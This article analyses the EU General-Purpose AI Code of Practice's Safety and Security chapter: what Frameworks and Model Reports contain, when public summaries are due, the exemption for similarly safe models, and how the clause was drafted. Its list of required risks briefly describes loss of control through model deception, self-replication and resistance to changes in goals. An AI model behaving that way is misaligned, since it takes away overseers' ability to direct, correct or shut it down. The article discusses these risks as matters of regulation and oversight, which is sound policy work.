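# Public summaries of safety frameworks and model reports under the EU AI Code of Practice

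## The EU Code and the two documents it requires

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code) is a set of voluntary commitments for companies that develop large AI models and offer them in the European Union (EU). The European Commission, the EU's executive arm, published it on 10 July 2025. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission describes the Code as a tool to help industry comply with the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), the EU's law on artificial intelligence. Independent experts wrote the Code's three chapters, which cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

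The Safety and Security chapter applies only to developers of the most advanced models. A developer that signs it (a signatory) agrees to write two documents. The Safety and Security Framework, or Framework, describes the company's standing approach to assessing and limiting the risk of large-scale harm from its models. The Safety and Security Model Report, or Model Report, explains why the company considers those risks acceptable for a particular model. Signatories send both documents in full to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models under the Act. They publish summaries only if and insofar as publication is necessary to assess or mitigate the risks.

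### Which models the chapter covers

The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that other companies can build into their own products. The models behind chatbots are familiar examples. As a working rule, the European Commission counts a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic).

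Some of these models also carry systemic risk. Article 3(65) of the Act defines this as a risk specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the model reaches so many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the products that others build on the model. The European Commission describes systemic risk more simply as the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at any given time.

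Capability is hard to measure, so the Act uses the amount of training computation instead. It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a hundred times the figure for general-purpose models. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, named GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet among the models in this category.

The experts who drafted the chapter already had concerns about the threshold of 10^25 operations when the Code came out. In a statement that accompanies the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the text, the chairs and vice-chairs said they had written it for about 5 to 15 providers. They cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years, and that most of these would by then be far behind the frontier. They wanted the Commission to raise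 or supplement the threshold and to give providers a quick way to contest the presumption. By May 2026, the European Commission said the threshold was under review. If it doesn't change, many smaller companies will have to meet duties designed for a few very large ones.

### What the AI Act requires, and what a signature gains

Article 53 of the Act applies to every provider of a general-purpose model, meaning the company that places the model on the market. The consolidated text of July 2026, which the European Commission reproduces in *Article 53*, gives the provider four duties. It must keep technical documentation, including evaluation results, ready for the AI Office and national authorities. It must give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. And it must publish a sufficiently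 detailed summary of the content it used for training. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses a systemic risk.

For models with systemic risk, Article 55 adds four more, set out in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*:

- to evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave;
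- to assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, whether they come from the model's development, its release or its use;
- to track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
- to protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

The summary of training content is the only document that these two articles require a provider to make public. Article 55 does not require providers to publish anything, and both articles apply the Act's confidentiality rules to whatever the authorities obtain.

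Article 55 requires companies to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks" but gives little detail about which tests to run or how much risk is too much. The Code supplies that detail, which accounts for most of its appeal. Providers may rely on it to demonstrate compliance until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, a technical standard that a European standards body adopts at the European Commission's request. A provider that follows neither a code nor a standard has to show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". The Commission promises signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than companies that demonstrate compliance in other ways.

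A signatory to the Code gets an agreed method for demonstrating compliance with the Act and a regulator that accepts the method as adequate, but it can still fail to carry the method out. The Code states among its objectives that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. CSET wrote that adherence brings a "presumption of conformity", so that regulators will assume a signatory complies with the Act. That seems too strong, because Articles 53 and 55 attach the presumption to harmonised standards and say only that providers may "rely on" codes.

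### Dates and signatories

The duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, about three weeks after the Code appeared. Any model released from that day has to comply, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains, but the Commission could not enforce the rules for the first year. During that year, the AI Office held what the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls technical compliance dialogues, in which it received information from providers and discussed how they assess and mitigate risk. The Commission gained enforcement powers, including the power to impose fines, on 2 August 2026, as it confirmed in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Providers of models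 with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* set a later deadline for older models: providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring any model that was on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance. This deadline applies to OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the chairs named in July 2025 as typical models with systemic risk.

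These dates appear to be unaffected by the AI Omnibus, a later law that changed parts of the Act's timetable. It delayed the rules for high-risk AI systems, a separate category, to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for those inside regulated products. The European Commission mentioned no such delay for general-purpose models when it described the changes. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* concluded, while the law was still under negotiation, that the delay would not directly affect the AI Office's powers over these models.

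In September 2026 the European Commission's list of signatories to the whole Code had 21 names. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and the French developer Mistral AI. The other 14 are Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, ServiceNow, WRITER, AI Studio Delta, Almawave, Bria AI, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Open Hippo and Pleias. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has to show in some other way that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright rules. Meta is not on the list, having announced before the duties took effect that it would not sign, as CSET reported at the time. The Act still applies to Meta, including all of Article 55 if it places a model with systemic risk on the EU market.

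The number of signatories is a poor estimate of how many companies must give the AI Office a Framework, because several are small firms that may have no model above the threshold. The Commission does not identify which of them do, but it says that most of the relevant providers have signed.

### The risks that every signatory must examine

Both documents are organised around systemic risks, and a signatory is not free to choose all of them. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, specify four that every signatory has to consider:

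- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The model could enable attacks or accidents, for instance by making it significantly easier for malicious people to design, acquire or use such weapons.
- Loss of control. People could lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down the model. Possible causes include deception, self-replication and a model's resistance to changes in its goals.
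- Cyber offence. The model could enable sophisticated attacks on a large scale, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
- Harmful manipulation. The model could help someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations, or of people who make high-stakes decisions, through persuasion, deception or personal targeting.

The signatory must then look for further systemic risks from its own model under five broad headings: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. When the European Commission announced the start of enforcement, it listed threats to fundamental rights alongside the four risks above. The Code instead treats fundamental rights as a heading under which to look for risks, and this difference affects how a company must set its limits.

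### What the Framework contains

A Framework covers the whole company. Under Measure 1.1, the signatory writes it taking into account the models it is developing, selling or using, so it also covers internal deployment (the use of a model within the company).

Its core is a set of risk tiers, which are levels of model capability, set in advance, that trigger stated safeguards. In an invented example for cyber offence, one tier might be the ability to break into well-defended networks without human help. Measure 4.1 requires measurable tiers, and at least one for each risk must lie above anything the model has reached. A signatory must use tiers for the four specified risks, but may use different criteria for other risks if tiers do not suit them. It must also justify its choice and explain how the tiers lead to a judgement that each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable.

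The company sets these levels itself. Neither the Act nor the Code contains a figure for how much risk of a biological attack is tolerable. According to CSET, the safeguard is that a company defines its limits beforehand and so cannot loosen them to suit a launch. This is largely right, but the protection is weaker than it sounds because the company may update its Framework. Each update needs a version number, a date and a changelog describing what changed and why, so the AI Office will see if a company moves a limit.

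For every tier, the Framework describes in general terms the safety and security measures that the signatory would need once a model reaches it. For each risk with tiers, the signatory must also estimate when it expects to have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached so far. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it can draw on surveys or on forecasts made with other developers, as long as the signatory gives its assumptions and uncertainties.

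Two further items deal with who decides. The signatory describes whether outsiders, including governments, have any influence on its decision to go ahead with a model, and by what process. (The results of independent evaluations do not count here, since the Model Report deals with them.) It also sets out who inside the company answers for systemic risk. Measure 8.1 divides this into four responsibilities:

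- oversight, which would normally fall to a committee of the board;
- ownership, for executives who run the business that creates the risk, such as a head of research;
- support and monitoring, for an executive such as a chief risk officer, who must not also run research or product development;
- assurance, meaning an independent check on whether the whole arrangement is adequate, for example by internal audit.

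Companies seem to have found this part of the chapter hard to apply. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) covers all of Commitment 8 but concentrates on Measure 8.1, which it describes as most in need of clarification, and ends with a detailed checklist.

In the Framework, the signatory also states when during a model's life it will run quick additional tests, such as after a certain amount of training compute or when access is widened, and how it will keep the Framework current. At least every 12 months, it must assess whether the Framework is still adequate and whether the company has followed it, including any instances where it did not.

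### What the Model Report contains

The Model Report shows how a company applies the rules in its Framework to an actual model, and is much more detailed than the Framework. Under Measure 7.1, the company must describe the model's architecture, training method and data, capabilities, tendencies and available versions. It must also specify how it intends the model to behave. This specification includes the system prompt, which is the standing instructions the model receives before a user types anything, and the topics on which the model should refuse instructions. The company must also say how it has used the model so far, including any use in developing or testing other models.

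The central part is the justification under Measure 7.2, in which the signatory argues in detail that the systemic risks are acceptable and states its safety margin. The margin allows for the possibility that the model may become more capable after the tests, that the tests may have missed something, and that people may find ways around the safeguards. A cautious company might, for instance, treat a tier as reached when test scores come close to it. The signatory must also list the foreseeable conditions under which its argument would no longer hold. This is useful because it commits the company in advance to what would make it reconsider. Finally, the signatory describes how it decided to proceed and whether outside evaluators had any part in the decision.

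Under Measure 7.3, the signatory reports all evaluation results relevant to the systemic risks, how it ran and scored each test, and how the scores compare with human scores where applicable. It also describes its elicitation, which means using better prompts, extra tools or further training to draw out the most a model can do. Weak elicitation can make a dangerous model look harmless, so a score means little without this information. The signatory also estimates the probability and severity of each risk, but it may express these estimates in words such as "moderate".

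For each relevant evaluation, the AI Office also receives at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs, and it can ask for more. The random selection matters more than the number of samples, though five is few for a test with hundreds of tasks, because a company choosing its own examples could pick flattering ones. Raw transcripts can also sometimes show that a model failed a task for a trivial reason. The company must also include any transcript that materially affects the understanding of a risk.

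The signatory then describes every safety measure it has put in place, how well the measures withstand deliberate attack, and what their limits are. It also states which attackers it aims to stop, from outside criminals to its own staff, and how its security measures do this.

The last part of Measure 7.3 covers the company's development plans, which few companies would want competitors to see. The company outlines the techniques and assets it intends to use to develop the model over the next six months (including any other AI systems), how it expects later models to differ, and which new safeguards it plans.

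Under Measure 7.4, the signatory attaches to its model report any available reports from independent evaluators and security reviewers, as far as confidentiality allows. Outside evaluation is the default. A signatory may go without it if the model is no riskier than one it has already assessed, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified, but the model report must then justify the omission. Under Measure 7.5, the signatory also tells the AI Office about anything in the model that changes the wider picture of risk, such as a new architecture that is far more efficient or written reasoning that has become harder for people to follow.

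### When the AI Office receives them

Most deadlines run from a model's release or from the moment a document is "confirmed", meaning it has the approvals the company's own rules require.

| Document | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Framework | The company confirms it within four weeks of notifying the Commission of the model, and at least two weeks before release. The AI Office gets access within five business days of confirmation. |
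| Framework update | Within five business days of confirmation |
| Model Report | By the time the model goes on the market |
| Model Report, if the company uses the permitted delay | Up to 15 business days later, with an interim report without delay |
| Model Report update | Within five business days of confirmation, and at least every six months for a company's most capable models |

The AI Office sees the Framework without redactions. A signatory may redact from the Model Report only what national security law requires it to withhold. Smaller companies may give less detail, and one report can cover several models if the work on one model's risks cannot be understood without the others.

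Only a signatory that the AI Office considers to be acting in good faith may use the delay of 15 business days, and its interim report must contain the justification and the material on changes to the wider risk picture. The test results, the samples and the description of the safeguards can come later. For up to three weeks after a launch, the AI Office may therefore have a company's argument that its model is acceptably safe without most of the evidence for it. Even when the full report is on time, the Code does not provide for the AI Office to approve a model before release, so the company makes that decision.

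After release, a signatory must revise the report whenever it has reasonable grounds to believe that the report's justification no longer holds. Such grounds could include a serious incident or a new tool that makes the model more capable. If the signatory itself changes the model in a way that requires an update, it must finish the new assessment and report before putting the changed version on the market. It must also update the report every six months, unless the model has not changed, a more capable one will replace it at the top of the signatory's range within a month, or the model counts as no riskier than one already assessed.

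Measure 7.7 mentions delivering the Model Report through a secure channel that the AI Office specifies or through a publicly accessible link. A company that published its entire Model Report online could therefore meet its duty to the AI Office by sending the link.

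## When a summary must be published and what it may leave out

The Code does not require companies to publish full Model Reports. Under Measure 10.2 of its Safety and Security chapter, signatories will publish summarised versions of their Framework and Model Reports, and of updates to them, "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". They may remove two kinds of material from these summaries. The measure also sets a minimum content for summaries of Model Reports and exempts models that are "similarly safe or safer" compared with one already assessed.

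Measure 10.2 creates a conditional duty. It uses the words "will publish", so a signatory that publishes nothing when the condition holds has broken its commitment. The Code's other two chapters encourage publication without requiring it (Zacherl, 2025, *Code of Practice*, an unofficial web edition by one of the vice-chairs). Under the Transparency chapter, signatories "are encouraged to consider" releasing their technical documentation to the public, and under the Copyright chapter, they "are encouraged" to publish a summary of their copyright policy. A signatory can decline to do either without breaking a commitment.

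The Code also includes unconditional duties to publish. Measure 3.5, for example, commits signatories to publish the criteria they use to choose which outside evaluators get access to a released model. Signatories must also publish summaries, but only under certain conditions.

### The condition of necessity

The words "if" and "insofar as" determine whether a company must publish a summary and how much it must include. A company might conclude that outsiders need to know how good its model is at breaking into networks and what stops customers from using it for that, but that nothing else in the report would help anyone manage a risk. It could then publish several pages on cyber offence and very little on the rest.

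The purpose also has two parts, assessing risk and reducing it, and either is enough. A summary can be necessary to assess a risk even if it does nothing to reduce it, for instance because researchers could use it to check the company's conclusion. Measure 10.2 does not specify whose assessment counts, but it can hardly be the signatory's own, since a company learns nothing from a summary of its own report.

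The glossary does not define "necessary", and the chapter assigns nobody to decide whether a summary is necessary. In practice the signatory decides first, because it holds the documents. Elsewhere in the chapter, a signatory that takes an exemption must justify in the Model Report why a model counts as similarly safe, or why no outside evaluator tested it. It has no such duty when it decides that a summary is unnecessary. Under Measure 10.1, however, signatories keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessment and mitigation, so that they can show the AI Office on request how they followed the chapter. A decision not to publish probably counts as one of these, so the AI Office could ask for the reasoning, but the public may never see it.

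Measure 10.2 also sets no deadline for publishing summaries or updating them, although the chapter sets deadlines in business days for sending documents to the AI Office and in calendar days for reporting serious incidents. Read literally, the measure would let a company release a model in January and publish the summary in September. That delay would be hard to defend if the summary was necessary to mitigate a risk, because the risk begins when the model is released. A hospital, for example, would lose eight months in which it could have prepared for what the model could do to its network.

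### What goes into a summary and what may come out

The Code sets no template or minimum length for these summaries. (The summary of training content that the Act requires follows a template from the AI Office.) The Code gives the company's website as an example of where to publish them.

A company may remove material either to keep its safety and security measures effective or to protect sensitive commercial information. For example, a list of phrasings that get past a filter on nerve agent questions would be useful mainly to attackers. A new training method may be a trade secret, which the company can keep from the public but not from the AI Office. The company doesn't have to mark where it removed something or explain why.

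Neither reason allows a company to remove material because it is embarrassing. In *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk given a month after the Code came out, Campos (2025), whose organisation SaferAI advises governments and companies on risk management, observed that nobody publishes the estimates of probability and severity that every Model Report must contain "for PR reasons", and doubted that the summaries would include them. That was a reasonable expectation, but a company that omits the estimates would have trouble calling them a trade secret or a security risk. It would do better to argue that a summary leaves out detail by its nature. Summarising therefore lets a company leave out more than the two permitted removals do, without having to give a reason.

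The minimum content requirement limits this only for Model Reports, whose summaries must include high-level descriptions of the risk assessment results and of the safety and security measures in place. The glossary's definition of "systemic risk assessment" covers identifying the risks, analysing them and determining whether they are acceptable. A summary should therefore state which risks the company identified, broadly what it found about each, and whether it judged them acceptable. A page of benchmark scores with no conclusion would fall short, as would a statement that the company had tested the model thoroughly and was satisfied. The minimum also seems to require all of the results, at least in outline, which is hard to reconcile with "insofar as necessary". A company that published only its findings on cyber offence would be describing only some of its results.

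Measure 10.2 sets no minimum content for summaries of Frameworks. Read literally, it would allow a page of general principles that mentioned no risk tiers. Such a page seems not to qualify as a summary, because it omits the core of the document, but that conclusion rests on the ordinary meaning of "summary" rather than on a stated minimum.

A signatory writes a Model Report before placing a model on the market, so a model that it keeps for its own research has no report to summarise, even though the Framework must take such models into account. Henry Papadatos, in AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), called the treatment of internal models a crucial gap because these models are a significant source of loss-of-control risk.

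### The exemption for similarly safe or safer models

A developer often releases several models at once, or a cheaper version of a model it has already tested. Repeating the full assessment for each would be expensive and reveal little. Campos gave the example of Anthropic training its large, medium and small models (Opus, Sonnet and Haiku) together. If the company can show that Opus is safe and applies similar safeguards to the other two, it has little extra to do for them and may skip the public summary.

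Appendix 2 sets out how a model qualifies. The company first needs something to compare it with, a "safe reference model". For a given systemic risk, this is a model that meets three conditions:

1. It was on the market before the Code came out on 10 July 2025, or it has gone through the full assessment, the company found its risks acceptable, and the AI Office has received its Model Report.
2. The company knows enough about its design, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards. The Code assumes this for a company's own models. For another developer's model, the company needs everything it would take to carry out the full assessment itself, including the parameters (the learned numbers that make up the model).
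3. There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

The company then compares the new model with the reference model, and the new one has to pass three tests:

1. **Risk scenarios.** Having looked for systemic risks in the new model, the company does not foresee any materially different way in which the harm could come about.
2. **Benchmark scores.** On relevant, state-of-the-art, lightweight benchmarks, meaning standard tests that are quick to run, the new model scores no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin of error. The company may disregard a small gain in capability that adds no material risk.
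3. **Known differences.** The company knows of no difference in design, capabilities, tendencies, safeguards or affordances (what the model has access to, such as tools) that could foreseeably make the risk materially greater. It also has no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk has grown.

The company chooses which benchmarks are relevant, so even the benchmark test, which looks the most objective, depends on its judgment. Zacherl's web edition adds a requirement, missing from the official PDF, that the benchmarks measure both general capabilities and those specific to the risk. Only the PDF names design and affordances in the test of known differences. Zacherl asks readers to treat any discrepancy as an error on the website, so the official wording applies. A company that relies on the exemption must in any case leave a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement error and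 gaps in its knowledge of the reference model.

The cut-off date allows some models to serve as reference models without any assessment under the Code. OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were all on the market by 10 July 2025, so they can qualify if the other two conditions hold. This is generous, because one of them might have reached a threshold for biological risk. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, lists Claude Opus 4 among the models whose developers took precautions for that reason. A new model that matches Claude Opus 4 would still need equivalent safeguards to pass the test of known differences.

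A reference model can also lose its status, for example if an incident shows that its risks were not acceptable. The company then has six months to find another reference model for every model that depended on it. If it does not, it must treat those models as subject to the whole chapter, including Measure 10.2. This is the only time limit in the chapter that affects the public summaries, and it does so indirectly.

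Appendix 2 assesses safety risk by risk, so a model may be similarly safe for manipulation but more dangerous for cyber offence. Measure 10.2 exempts a model from the publication requirement if it "is a similarly safe or safer model", but does not specify for which risks. The chapter's exemption from six-monthly Model Report updates covers only models that qualify for each identified systemic risk. The publication exemption presumably needs the same condition, since otherwise a model could be exempt by qualifying for only one risk.

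For Frameworks, the exemption applies only if all of a signatory's models are similarly safe or safer. This could help a company that builds on another developer's published model and stays below that model's level, but it does not help a company at the frontier.

### Why a new flagship cannot use the exemption

Companies release a new flagship model because it can do more than the last one. If it scores clearly higher on a benchmark relevant to one of the systemic risks, it fails the benchmark test for that risk, even with the allowance for small gains. New abilities may also create new risk scenarios. For example, a model that can work for a day without supervision could carry out an attack that its predecessor could only describe.

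A company also cannot rely on a rival's stronger model unless it knows that model well enough to have assessed it. CSET's summary of the exemption, that companies need to publish only when a model could pose more risk than others already on the EU market, is close but leaves out this condition. Neither OpenAI nor Google knows the other's unpublished models that well. A developer behind the frontier might be able to compare its model with a sufficiently documented one whose parameters anyone can download, but a leading developer will usually have only its own earlier models, which the new one has surpassed.

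The exemption does not apply to the models that matter most, so a company can decline to publish a summary for them only if publication is not necessary.

### How often publication is necessary

On a narrow reading, signatories seldom have to publish a summary. The AI Office already has both documents in full, and if it can assess the risks with the complete evidence, a shortened public version adds little. The condition must also have some effect, since the drafters could have written "signatories will publish" without it.

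The Code's legal status supports the same conclusion. The European Commission states that the Code does not create new obligations or extend existing ones, and Article 55 obliges companies to assess and mitigate systemic risks but not to publish anything. So Measure 10.2 can require publication only as a means of managing risk, which would explain why its condition repeats the verbs "assess" and "mitigate". By this argument, however, if publication is necessary to mitigate a risk, the duty to publish comes from the Act itself and would also bind a developer that never signed the Code.

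CSET read the clause narrowly in a critical article in July 2025. It wrote that the chapter does not offer much transparency, that signatories need to publish summaries only "under limited conditions", and that this significantly reduces public scrutiny. The article is evidence that an informed reader found the duty weak, but it does not argue that the duty should be read that way.

Under the wide reading, a summary is the norm for any model outside the exemption. Three points in the text support this reading, some more strongly than others.

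Under Recital (i), one of the introductory paragraphs that guide interpretation, signatories will interpret every measure in light of the objective to assess and mitigate systemic risks. The recital describes this "purposive interpretation" as particularly important because AI develops so quickly. A company that searched the wording for a way to avoid a useful disclosure would be reading against this recital. But because the objective is to manage risk, the recital does not support publishing information solely because citizens have a right to know it.

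The glossary divides risk mitigations into safety, security and governance mitigations, and it counts Commitments 1 and 7 to 10 as governance mitigations. Measure 10.2 is part of Commitment 10, so publishing a summary is by definition a way of mitigating risk, not mere public relations. This doesn't show that publication is necessary in a given case. If it did, the condition that publication be necessary would always be met and would be pointless. The drafters might have classed Commitment 10 as a governance mitigation because it also covers the records that companies keep for the AI Office.

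The exemption itself is the best of the three. Under Measure 10.2, publication "is not necessary" for a similarly safe or safer model. There would be little reason to excuse the least risky models if publication were rarely necessary for the others. Strictly, a rule that something is unnecessary in one case does not make it necessary in all the rest, and drafters sometimes add an exemption only to reassure people. Still, the drafters used the word "necessary" in both places, and the natural inference is that they expected the answer to differ between the two groups.

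The glossary also gives some guidance on "necessary", because it defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary" for assessing or mitigating systemic risk. The chapter commits signatories to "appropriate" safety measures, such as filtering training data and limiting access to vetted users. Few of these are indispensable, because a company could usually get the same result another way. If they can still be necessary in the drafters' sense, the word means something like "needed to do the job properly", and a summary can meet that standard too.

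The main argument for the narrow reading also has a flaw. The AI Office always receives the Framework and the Model Report. If that were enough to make publication unnecessary, no signatory would ever have to publish a summary, and Measure 10.2 would have no effect. So the summaries must be for someone else, and the chapter suggests that their readers could include other providers. Signatories are expected to study other companies' models when analysing their own risks, for example through market analyses, and they must take account of incidents involving similar models. The glossary defines "best practice" as what providers accept among themselves as the best way to assess and mitigate risk, and they can hardly accept methods they have never seen. Papadatos likewise expected the summaries to enable public scrutiny and peer review of safety practices.

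A published summary reaches people the AI Office has not thought of. A defender of the narrow reading could reply that the Office can pass on whatever other companies need, and the chapter does provide for signatories to consider information the Office sends them. But the Office would have to know which hospital, laboratory or rival developer needed which fact, and the Act's confidentiality rules apply to what it receives from companies.

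On balance, the wide reading is better for a new flagship model. A company that releases its most capable model yet should expect to publish something, and should have a particular reason if it does not. The case for publishing a lot is weaker, because the phrase "insofar as necessary", the summary form and the two permitted removals all favour a short document. Campos assumed that companies would publish summaries, but was unsure how much they would improve transparency for people outside government. He suggested that other jurisdictions could be more prescriptive about what companies must share.

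A company can also partly settle in advance whether publication is necessary, by including disclosure in its framework. METR's template contains an invented risk tier for models that can carry out substantial AI research. One safeguard at that tier is to disclose the capability to governments, safety organisations and the public so that society can prepare, even if the model is only for internal use. METR warns that the template does not necessarily represent its view of an ideal Framework. A signatory that adopted such a tier would have stated, in a document it sends to the AI Office, that disclosure is part of how it mitigates the risk, so it could not easily claim afterwards that publication was unnecessary.

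### Summaries of the Code that omit the condition

Some accounts of the Code overstate the duty to publish. Papadatos wrote in AI Frontiers that companies "must publish" summarised versions of both documents, and mentioned neither the condition nor the exemption. He knew the text well, having given feedback on it during drafting. He may have considered the condition a formality, but he gave no argument for that.

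The opening overview of METR's template commits its imaginary developer to publishing summaries "as necessary". The later section on public documentation omits that condition and keeps only the exemption for similarly safe models. A company that copied that section into its own Framework would be promising more than the Code requires.

These texts show how easily people come to assume the wide reading, but they are poor evidence for what the clause means because neither discusses it. A reader who relied on them might also conclude that a signatory with no published summary has clearly broken the Code, when the company may have a defence.

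### A worked example with three models

The scores below are invented. A company's old flagship went through the full assessment last year, and the AI Office has its Model Report. The company now plans a new flagship and a smaller distilled model, which it trains to imitate the new flagship's answers at a fraction of the cost. Six months later it will give the new flagship tools to browse the web and run programs on other computers. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved on one lightweight benchmark for each of the four specified risks, with a measurement error of about two points.

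| Benchmark | Old flagship | New flagship | Distilled model | New flagship with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | 54 | 67 | 58 | 68 |
| Cyber offence | 40 | 62 | 49 | 79 |
| Working without supervision (loss of control) | 31 | 48 | 35 | 60 |
| Persuasion (harmful manipulation) | 50 | 51 | 47 | 51 |

**The new flagship** has only one possible reference model, the old flagship, which it beats by 13, 22 and 17 points on the first three benchmarks. The gap on persuasion is within the measurement error, so the new model may count as similarly safe for manipulation, which could spare the company an outside evaluation of that risk. But if a model must qualify for every risk to be exempt from publication, the new flagship is not exempt. The company has to decide whether a summary is necessary, and on the wide reading it will normally publish one.

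The distilled model is not exempt when compared with the old flagship, because it scores nine points higher on cyber offence. It scores lower than the new flagship on everything, so it is exempt on that comparison if it runs behind the same filters and the company foresees no new risk scenario. However, the new flagship becomes a reference model only once the AI Office has received its Model Report. If the company launches both models on the same day and delays the flagship's full report, as the Code permits, the AI Office will have only an interim version, and it is unclear whether that is enough.

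The result would change if the company let people download the distilled model. Users could then run it without the filters, which is a known difference in safeguards that could increase the risk.

The exempt model is also more capable than the company's best model of a year earlier. Each new flagship raises the capability level below which the company does not have to publish a summary. The exemption requires the AI Office to have the flagship's report, but it does not require a public summary of that report. If the company decided that a summary of the flagship was unnecessary, it could release the whole family without publishing anything under Measure 10.2.

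**The new flagship with tools.** The parameters have not changed, but the glossary treats versions with different tools as different versions, and comparisons between models treat each version separately. The version with tools scores 17 points higher on cyber offence and 12 points higher on working without supervision than the one without. It therefore fails the benchmark test, and the new tools are also a difference in affordances. The company must finish a new assessment and an updated Model Report before it releases this version. Measure 10.2 covers updates, so the question is again whether publication is necessary, and a jump this large makes it hard to argue that it is not. But there is still no deadline for publication, so for a while the AI Office could have the new cyber results while the public summary described a model without tools. A trivial addition, such as a calculator, would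 probably leave the scores and risks unchanged and require no update.

### What a lawful summary may omit

The table below compares the full documents with the least that the text allows a company to publish when a summary is due. It describes the ordinary case. But if outsiders needed a particular item to assess or mitigate a risk, "insofar as necessary" could require the company to include it, subject to the two removals.

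Campos thought it unclear whether the public summaries would include outside evaluators' reports, and Measure 10.2 does not require it. However, the evaluators may publish their findings themselves. Under Measure 3.5, a signatory must give some of them free access to its models after release, unless the model is similarly safe or safer. The signatory may not normally delay or block publication for more than 30 business days after learning of the findings, as long as the evaluators follow its disclosure rules.

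| Item | Full document | May a lawful summary omit it? |
|---|---|---|
| Risk tiers and the reasons for them | Framework | Yes by the letter, though little of the Framework would be left |
| Safeguards required at each tier | Framework | Yes |
| Forecasts of when models will pass the next tier | Framework | Yes |
| Influence of governments and other outsiders on decisions | Framework | Yes |
| Who is responsible for systemic risk in the company | Framework | Yes |
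| Results of the risk assessment, including whether the risks are acceptable | Model Report | No, but a high-level description is enough |
| Safety and security measures in place | Model Report | No, but a high-level description is enough, without details that would help attackers |
| Detailed justification for accepting the risks, and the safety margins | Model Report | Yes, apart from the conclusion |
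| Conditions under which the justification would no longer hold | Model Report | Yes |
| Estimates of probability and severity | Model Report | Probably, if the summary describes each risk in general terms |
| Individual test scores and how the company obtained them | Model Report | Yes |
| Random samples of the model's inputs and outputs | Model Report | Yes |
| Reports from outside evaluators and security reviewers | Model Report | Yes |
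| Architecture, training method and training data | Model Report | Yes |
| Intended behaviour of the model, including the system prompt | Model Report | Yes |
| Which attackers the security measures should stop | Model Report | Yes |
| Development plans for the next six months | Model Report | Yes |
| Technical advances that change the wider picture of risk | Model Report | Yes |

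## Why the duty is conditional and who can enforce it

The first two of the Code's three drafts would have committed signatories to publishing their Frameworks and a document on each model, whether or not publication was necessary. The third draft, released in March 2025, added the necessity condition now in Measure 10.2, after companies had objected that publishing full Model Reports was too burdensome and went beyond the AI Act.

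### How the clause changed

The November 2024 draft committed signatories to "appropriate public transparency" by publishing their Framework and their Safety and Security Reports, an earlier name for Model Reports. The aim was to help the public, the AI Office and companies that build on the models understand and mitigate systemic risks. A company could redact information if publishing it would substantially increase systemic risk. It could also redact sensitive commercial information, but only if publication would reveal it "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". A company might therefore have had to publish a trade secret if the public stood to benefit enough.

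The drafters had doubts about the measure from the start. Below its text, they asked which kinds of transparency might increase risk rather than reduce it, and how much of a burden publication would be when companies already published system cards, which describe a model's capabilities, tests and safeguards.

The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published on 19 December 2024, would have required signatories to publish at least the Framework and, for each model, either the Model Report or one of several "similar documents", such as a system card. This eased the duty because a company could meet it with a document it would probably have published anyway. In an explanatory note, the chairs wrote that providers had found publishing Model Reports overly burdensome and beyond the requirements of the Act. The chairs also presented letting companies redact commercial information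 as a way of easing the duty, although the November draft had already allowed it in almost the same words.

The December draft also included provisional deadlines. A company would publish a new version of its Framework within 15 working days of sending it to the AI Office, and a Model Report within five days of the model's release in the EU. In the same five days, it would publish a summary, such as a system card, with the risk assessment results and the safeguards in place. The drafters called these deadlines "potential key performance indicators", and *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2025) dropped all such indicators. That is probably why Measure 10.2 has no deadline. The description of what a summary should cover remains, nearly unchanged, as the minimum content for summaries of Model Reports.

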